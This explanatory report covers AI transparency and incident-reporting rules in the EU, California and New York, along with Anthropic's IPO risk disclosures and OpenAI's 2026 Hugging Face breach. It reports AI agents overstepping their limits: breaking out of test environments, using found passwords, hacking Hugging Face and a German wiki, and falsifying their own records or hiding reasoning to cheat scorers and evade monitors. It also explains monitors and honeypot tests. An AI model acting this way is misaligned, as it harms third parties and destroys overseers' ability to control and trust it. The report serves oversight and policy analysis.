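| AI Office | Full Model Report | Success rates with and without safeguards, how the test worked, sample transcripts, and the transcript of the escape |
| California | The public transparency report | A summary of the cyber assessment and its result; the Attorney General could seek more in an investigation |
| Business customer | Technical documentation and the public report | How to use the model and its general limitations; test details only if the contract provides them |
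| Outside researcher | The public report and the released model | The summary, plus whatever the researcher can find out with the safeguards on |
| The public | The public report | The summary |

Companies often publish more than the minimum. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards contain many test scores, and one might well include the "12 of 20" result. But the company chooses whether to publish that result, and the researcher in this example couldn't reproduce it because the released model would have its safeguards on.

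### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as part of Form S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. It filed publicly on 26 October, so the SEC had a version almost five months before the public did. The company raised $81.3 billion in November, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

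The prospectus has an unusually long risk section. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 pages for SpaceX, which also develops AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length is weak evidence of candour. Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas* points out that a company has an interest in listing every danger, because shareholders find it harder to sue over something it warned them about.

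Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Xataka reports that an error had left the models connected to the internet and that some sessions lasted up to 34 hours. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

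Anthropic also warned in its S-1 that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company added that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

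NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also described its release decisions as judgement calls and could not guarantee that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Its filters might fail, become outdated or be switched off by accident, and its checks on customers vary with the channel they buy through. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", which could force the company to withdraw or retrain a model.

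Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published a month before the filing, described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". This is compatible with the prospectus, which covers the company's future rather than one model at one time. Anthropic had already acknowledged some of the prospectus's doubts in its August risk report and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

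A system card gives test results for a named model, so a reader can dispute them. Most of the warnings that reporters quoted from the prospectus describe what "could" or "may" happen, without indicating how likely it is. But the prospectus covers the commercial setting, which a system card seldom does and which matters to anyone judging a close decision to release. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Nolan also reports a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

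Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. Mills called it "unusually candid", whereas thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot" and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. They were probably comparing the filing with different things. A warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and a reader wouldn't infer a probability that high from a statement that AI "could" pose such a risk.

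Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had written little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Securities law requires companies to disclose what might reduce the value of their shares. In the hospital example, investors would probably learn about the escape if it could lead to lawsuits, but the 12 successful attacks might appear only as a general warning that criminals could misuse the model.

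The SEC doesn't check whether a company has described its models correctly. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. Shareholders create most of the pressure to be accurate, because they can sue over a misleading prospectus. After an $81.3 billion share sale, their claims could far exceed the $1 million per violation that California can seek for a misleading safety report.

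### The publication record

Developers have sometimes published system cards weeks after a model came into use, whereas investors get a prospectus before they buy. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a brief first model card for it about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later.

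SB 53 would now make this kind of delay hard to defend. It requires a large developer to publish its report by the time it makes the model available to others. The only exception is access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and a public release labeled "experimental" would probably not qualify if anyone could use the model for ordinary work.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and the effects of a model once people use it. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

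The researchers changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the 18-point fall doesn't measure how much more secretive the same companies became. The index also measures openness in general, so a company can score well by describing its training data while publishing little about dangerous capabilities. The 2025 scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has worked, though they can serve as a baseline.

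By the autumn of 2026, omissions from the reports were the more pressing problem at the leading companies. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 had no tracked category for manipulation, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gave no clear score for the higher biological threshold. Neither omission clearly breaks SB 53, which doesn't cover political manipulation and requires only summaries of results. Both companies should have given the AI Office a fuller account. Its officials could compare that account with the public one, but their duty of confidentiality would limit what they could disclose about a discrepancy.

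## Models used only inside the company

Most of the documents described so far come out when a company releases a model, but its own staff usually start using the model weeks or months earlier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave access to only a small group of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. These periods have probably become shorter since, though outsiders often don't know how long they last.

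Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Customers use a model through filters, and the model can access only what they connect it to. Inside the company, the same model may be able to edit code, start training runs and access its own weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. If a misaligned model planted a flaw in the code that trains its successor, the company might release only the successor, and tests at release might not reveal where the flaw came from.

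Some models never reach the public. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. A disclosure rule that depends on release would then not cover the models that most affect the pace of progress.

One advantage of release as a trigger is that everyone can tell when it happened. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that internal models change all the time through further training. As a result, there is often no obvious day on which to report. Release is also a sensible time to assess misuse by customers, but a malicious employee or a model that escapes control can do harm even if no customer has access to the model.

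### Whether EU law covers internal use

The AI Act doesn't clearly state whether its duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in a legal analysis, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, concludes that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act.

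The Act's definitions support him. The duties fall on "providers", and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Legislators sensibly did not want researchers to go through a full compliance process for every experiment.

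The argument for a broader reading is that using a model for work is different from studying it. Once engineers rely on a model to write a product's code, it is hard to call that research on the model. Apollo Research argues that the Act could apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally, or when people in the EU use the system's output, for example if a foreign developer shares it with staff in Europe.

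The European Commission accepts part of this argument. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act's preamble exempts other purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

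Suppose a company doesn't release a new model but uses it internally in three ways. Testing it on hacking tasks in a closed environment looks like the activity that Article 2(8) excludes. Using it to maintain the software behind a paid chatbot may well be essential to a service. Generating training data for the next model is harder to classify, because the data are used for research now and for a product later.

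Companies that signed the Code have a weaker case for the narrow reading. In the first recital of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before it goes on the market. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission treats the first large pre-training run as the start of the lifecycle. Delaney and colleagues add that the Code's glossary counts a signatory's own use of a model as "use", and that signatories must protect against sabotage or escape by the models.

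A company could reply that the Code only describes how to fulfil the Act's duties and can't create duties where the Act doesn't apply. It could also argue that the "lifecycle" sets how far back the provider of a released model should look, and doesn't cover models that are never released. The Model Report fits this interpretation fairly well, since it covers earlier internal use but is due only when the model goes on the market.

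Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the Commission's subsequent guidelines contain no significant explanation. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

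The Commission then told MLex (2026) that internal use, including this kind of testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thought the Act would need an update if the exemption covered such models. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it's unclear whether a test counts as real-world testing if the model breaks out by accident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, argued that the exemption could not create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

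The Commission's approach, which depends on what the company does with the model, is probably the easiest to defend. It gives some weight to the research exemption without letting a company avoid the Act by calling all its work research. In practice, however, a company may not be able to tell on which day its engineers' use of a model became "essential" to a service, and all the duties of a released model could start on that day.

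### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 avoids this problem by dealing with internal use separately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing that September, explains that to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A model that stays inside the company therefore never needs a public transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing.

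The public learns about internal use mainly from the company's safety framework. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house.

The summaries are confidential. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries under California's Public Records Act. From January 2027, the office must send legislators an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover the summaries.

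An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of risk assessments of internally used models. According to the committee's analysis, legislators replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries, one of several changes they made "to address opposition concerns" after the committee first approved the bill 10 to 0. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

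After the concessions, the committee's analysis still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, while Anthropic supported it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week. It gave no separate reason for making the internal assessments confidential. There are good security reasons to keep some details secret, but they don't explain why the public should get no summary.

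The duty also has two gaps. First, a company has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, but its own framework largely determines how often and how thoroughly it assesses risk. Second, if a company started using a new model the day after it sent a summary, Cal OES might not hear about the model for three months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, less than half that time.

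New York's RAISE Act adopts nearly the same text. Large developers will have to cover internal use in their frameworks and send confidential summaries, normally every quarter, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office will focus mainly on AI, so it may be better prepared to read the summaries than an emergency-services agency.

In Illinois, the annual audits under SB 315 may matter most here. If a company's framework covers internal use, an auditor could check whether the company keeps its commitments about unreleased models.

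### What a company could disclose

The state laws don't specify what a good summary contains, but Charnock and colleagues suggest questions it could answer. They define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it. This is sensible because a released model may have far wider permissions inside the company than outside it.

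| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from released ones; its scores on tests of AI research; internal models' share of the computing power for running models | Shows how fast capability is growing, and where | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | The model's tasks; how long it works without human direction; how much of its work on training an expert reviews | Shows how far an error or sabotage could spread | Reveals valuable working methods; may attract criticism |
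| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Lets outside experts find weaknesses | Helps an attacker, or the model, to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Shows whether the company has prepared for insider threats and accidents | May embarrass the company or discourage honest self-examination |

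The same disclosure can reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose a company reports that its internal models now use 40% of the computing power it spends on running models, up from 10% a year earlier. A regulator might conclude that the company is automating its research and ask about oversight, while a rival might draw the same conclusion and automate its own research faster. Charnock and colleagues would let the company publish a rougher figure, or give the exact one only to regulators or to outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement.

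For safeguards, they distinguish between how a company trains a model to behave well and how it detects misbehavior. Describing the training methods generally reveals no specific weakness. But an attacker or a misaligned model could evade a monitoring system more easily if it knew exactly what the system looks for, so the company should share those details only through secure channels. Companies have already published some information of this kind. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had allowed 24 hours for alignment tests before Mythos Preview went into wide internal use.

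Governance disclosures can also backfire. If one company reveals weak internal rules, others may cite them to argue that their own rules are good enough. A company that has to publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reviews would reduce the second problem, but they accept that a regulator could still dislike the findings under any arrangement.

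They would start with four disclosures that they consider especially useful and not very burdensome: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last is a good choice because outsiders can track the proportion over time. But it could mislead if reviewers spend only ten seconds on each change, which is presumably why the company would also describe its review methods.

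A company could describe its internal use of models in a system card, but it would then report only when it released a model and might leave out internal work unrelated to that model. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because others can check later claims against published frameworks. This argument seems too optimistic for confidential reports, which journalists and researchers can't compare with anything.

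Companies may be willing to publish some of this information, as OpenAI did in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's internal perplexity measurements, which indicate how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

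According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge once the logarithm of perplexity fell below 0.8. Pachocki expected more abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7, but he did not know what they would be and warned that OpenAI might not be testing for them. He also wanted developers to agree on transparency standards for testing such models before their first use, rather than before release.

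OpenAI's published perplexity chart included a model that nobody outside the company could use. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart showed a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different data and split text into tokens differently. It also doesn't show what staff do with the model.

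### Means, motive and opportunity

In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a guide by Delaney and colleagues for the people who prepare and read the confidential reports. The guide sets out a single format designed to work in California, New York and the EU. It covers two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals one. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's research, a catastrophic attack, or a stolen copy of the model.

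For each threat, the company asks whether the model or the insider has the means to cause serious harm, a motive to do it, and an opportunity to do it undetected. The report should be a safety case that draws on evidence about all three.

Take a model that reviews a company's code:

- **Means:** the company would report the model's scores on software and hacking tests, and whether it can reason in ways that people can't read.
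- **Motive:** it would report "honeypot" tests, in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave, along with any real misbehaviour.
- **Opportunity:** it would list the model's permissions and report how often monitors catch deliberate attempts at sabotage.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the guide asks for all three kinds of evidence. If the model behaves well in 200 honeypot tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 1.5%, because a model with that rate would pass all 200 about 5% of the time. If monitors miss 5% of sabotage attempts, up to 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.075% of the model's chances to do harm could end in undetected sabotage. That is up to 7.5 cases in 10,000 chances, compared with up to 150 without monitors. The true figure could be higher if the model recognised the honeypots as tests, or if it attempted sabotage only when it expected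 the monitors to miss it.

Arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm will weaken as models improve. Access controls and monitoring can support a strong argument if testers regularly try to defeat them, but a model with superhuman hacking skills may find weaknesses the testers missed. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about a model's motives to matter most in the long run, but motives are very hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims.

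To address misuse by insiders, the company would report how much more the internal model helps with dangerous tasks than public models do, how the company vets staff, and how many people have each level of access, including access to helpful-only versions. Delaney and colleagues want this information in a separate confidential annex because it could guide a malicious employee. They think the reports are needed partly because companies' defences are incomplete. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged in February 2026 that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders.

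The guide also addresses the slowness of quarterly reporting. A company would report on any internal system that is riskier than anything it has released, for instance because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the new system undermines the previous safety case, the company would send an update within 14 days. Under this rule, regulators would have received a report on Mythos Preview by about 10 March 2026, four weeks before the public announcement. If little has changed, a quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the last one.

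Each report would include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. These requirements would make a selective report easier to spot. The standard for acceptable risk is more doubtful. A company would only have to argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools. Each model could pass this test while the total risk grew, as could also happen if companies were allowed to justify their models by pointing to their rivals' models. The comparison also works poorly for sabotage, because the public has no access to the company's training systems.

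### Employees' fears about unreleased models

In November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, who described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

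The sources gave two main reasons. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, including by bypassing safety restrictions. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

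With so many sources, this is unlikely to be one employee's grievance. But worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the number of sources doesn't show how common the view is. Readers also can't tell which models the sources meant or what the tests found. The claims about hidden reasoning do fit Anthropic's warning to investors a month earlier that its models had become better at concealing their objectives.

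The companies and outside researchers were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a variation in which companies would offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. If a company considered a model too dangerous to release and kept it entirely to itself, the confidential summary for Cal OES might be one of the few documents it still had to send to anyone, so the public could learn less about that model than about released ones.

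An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility started in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, the spokesperson said, citing a recent pause in training that allowed it to improve security. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called on Democrats to make oversight of the labs a priority and said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

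## Reporting incidents

Model Reports and quarterly summaries reach governments on a schedule or when a company releases a model. If a model causes harm between those dates, the authorities need to hear about it sooner. Both the EU and the American states therefore require developers to report certain incidents within days. The European rules cover a fairly wide range of harms and require a series of increasingly detailed reports, whereas the state laws cover a few extreme events and require only one short report.

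### Staged reports in Europe

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under Article 3, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment.

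The Code replaces "undue delay" with fixed limits, which start when a signatory learns that its model was involved. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists them:

| Time limit | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights |
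| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights |

A company must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, probably because officials can still limit the damage from an attack that is spreading, while it may take longer to trace a death to a model. The company must report deaths and infrastructure failures even if it only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused them.

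In the first report, the company gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. Where it doesn't yet know the answer, it can say so. It then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including what the model produced, what prompted it and which safeguards failed.

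If criminals use a model to attack a company on 1 March and the police tell the developer on 10 March, the five-day limit expires on 15 March, two weeks after the attack. Counting from discovery is fair, since developers can't report what they don't know, but it gives a developer with poor monitoring more time. In its reporting template, published in November 2025, the Commission tries to reduce this problem by asking companies to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong. It also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

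### Four kinds of incident in state law

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
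- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these definitions can apply before anyone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under these definitions to report the theft until it led to an injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this an exceptionally high bar for a requirement that imposes little burden. They also point out that a government would be unlikely to need a report to learn of an event that had killed dozens of people.

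SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to Cal OES after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York will allow 72 hours for an ordinary report. The California report includes the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 doesn't require a later report on causes. Members of the public can also report incidents under the act, which could help if they notice something before the developer does.

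### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when two of them, running as agents, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, and a research model that it used only internally.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could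 cheat it.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use an internal system to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity in the research network | Responders trace it to the hacking test and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
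| 5 July | Responders investigate an outage of the internal system | They find that agents had gained administrator access, and take the system offline |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents get back onto the internet | The new activity goes undetected |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI is unaware of the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unidentified attacker | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
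| 19–20 July | A new alert leads to a wider investigation | OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face, realises that its agents were probably responsible and says so |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | |

For four days after the announcement, Hugging Face didn't know whose models had broken in, and OpenAI had evidence about the agents but hadn't connected it to Hugging Face. An office that received early reports from both might have made the connection sooner. European law already requires many victims to report. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, an organisation covered by EU data protection law normally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, whether the attacker is a person or a machine. The AI Act's duty is unusual because it falls on the model's developer, which is better placed than the victim to explain why the model attacked.

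OpenAI's first public account, its July statement (OpenAI, 2026), did not mention the warnings from May, June and early July, and described the research model as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI added that the model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. The legal arguments below depend partly on whether a developer planned to put a model on the market.

By late August, OpenAI was more forthcoming. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company should have responded sooner to some early signals and that weaknesses in escalating them contributed to the incident. The leaders handling the outage in July had not understood how much the agents were communicating, although an internal team had seen part of this in May. Staff had detected several pieces of the problem but lacked a reliable way to recognise its importance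 and tell the people who could stop the tests.

This chronology comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but their review did not cover the company's response, so they could not confirm who had known what. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, with the power to interview staff and run the models involved.

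### Did California require a report?

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in July. The breach clearly doesn't fit the first three kinds of critical safety incident, since nobody died or was injured and no reported loss came near $1 billion. Only the fourth kind might apply, and Arnold and Llerena divided it into its elements soon after the breach became public.

They began with deception. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but this might only mean that they used every available way to complete the task. Outsiders didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything, but the later investigation provided some evidence that they had. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied clearly showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications.

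That makes deception much easier to argue, though the agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could say that a scorer measures performance and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". A prosecutor could reply that staff would rely on the same records to learn what the agents had done. This reply seems stronger the more the falsified records would have misled an investigator.

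The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. Its test was designed to elicit hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

They thought the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. Financial harm was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase the risk of a catastrophe somewhat. OpenAI has since strengthened the case that this element was met by calling the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That matches one of the causes in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but stealing data from an AI platform falls far below the scale of harm the definition also requires.

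Arnold and Llerena's conclusion that it was unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report still seems right, although the evidence from August makes a duty more likely. The timing supports their main criticism of the law. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, any report was due by 4 August, but the findings about falsified transcripts came out more than three weeks later. A developer may need to finish an investigation to know whether the law requires a report, even though one purpose of the report is to prompt an investigation.

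The public might not know whether OpenAI reported to Cal OES, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. New York and Illinois will have the same definition and the same uncertainty starting in January 2027.

### Did the EU require one?

European specialists disagree about whether the breach was reportable under the AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, concludes that it probably fell outside the reporting rules. He relies on the research exemption in Article 2(8) and on the reporting duty's link to models already on the market.

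His argument fits the research model much better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could already buy Sol, even though OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. The involvement of a model already on sale gives the AI Office a way to require a report without first settling whether the Act covers unreleased models. If the research model had acted alone, the office would have had to rely on weaker support, such as a passage in the Act's preamble about serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

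The next breach may well involve only an unreleased model. As Küsters points out, developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

Even for Sol, someone would have to show that the incident was serious. HSF Kramer noted in July that its seriousness would depend on the consequences, which the companies were still investigating. Nobody died, and a platform for AI developers isn't obviously critical infrastructure, but Hugging Face lost credentials and some private data. If the data included personal information, the breach might count as an infringement of fundamental rights. The cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems might also count as serious harm to property. The companies haven't published the facts needed to support either argument.

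The Code applies more clearly to the breach because its list of deadlines includes cyberattacks, and OpenAI is a signatory. A signatory could argue that the five-day limit covers only attacks that also cause one of the AI Act's four kinds of harm, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity. But a company that stayed silent on these grounds about an attack by its own models would struggle to persuade the AI Office that it was following the Code in good faith.

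Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. Anthropic's incidents were break-ins during its own cybersecurity tests. By that account, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, well within five days of 20 July. The officials expected more information from both companies and hadn't decided whether to follow up formally. They didn't say what OpenAI had told them or whether it had filed a formal report of a serious incident. The Commission had little leverage at that point, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

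An earlier report might have been more useful. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. If this had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it within five days, by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. It probably didn't count, because the only known harm then was to OpenAI's own research systems, and officials couldn't have done much with one day's notice. But to describe the chain of events in a report, OpenAI would have had to ask which staff had seen similar behaviour before, and the team from May could have answered.

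### The German wiki

Two months before the breach, other OpenAI agents had started using DseWiki, a largely dormant website in Germany that volunteer programmers could edit, as a message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post, and that they found a way around the restriction. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) cites the researchers' count of 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. Other news reports give about 18,000 posts. Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

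The public learned of this from outsiders. TNW's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes how Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. Reuters reported their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report.

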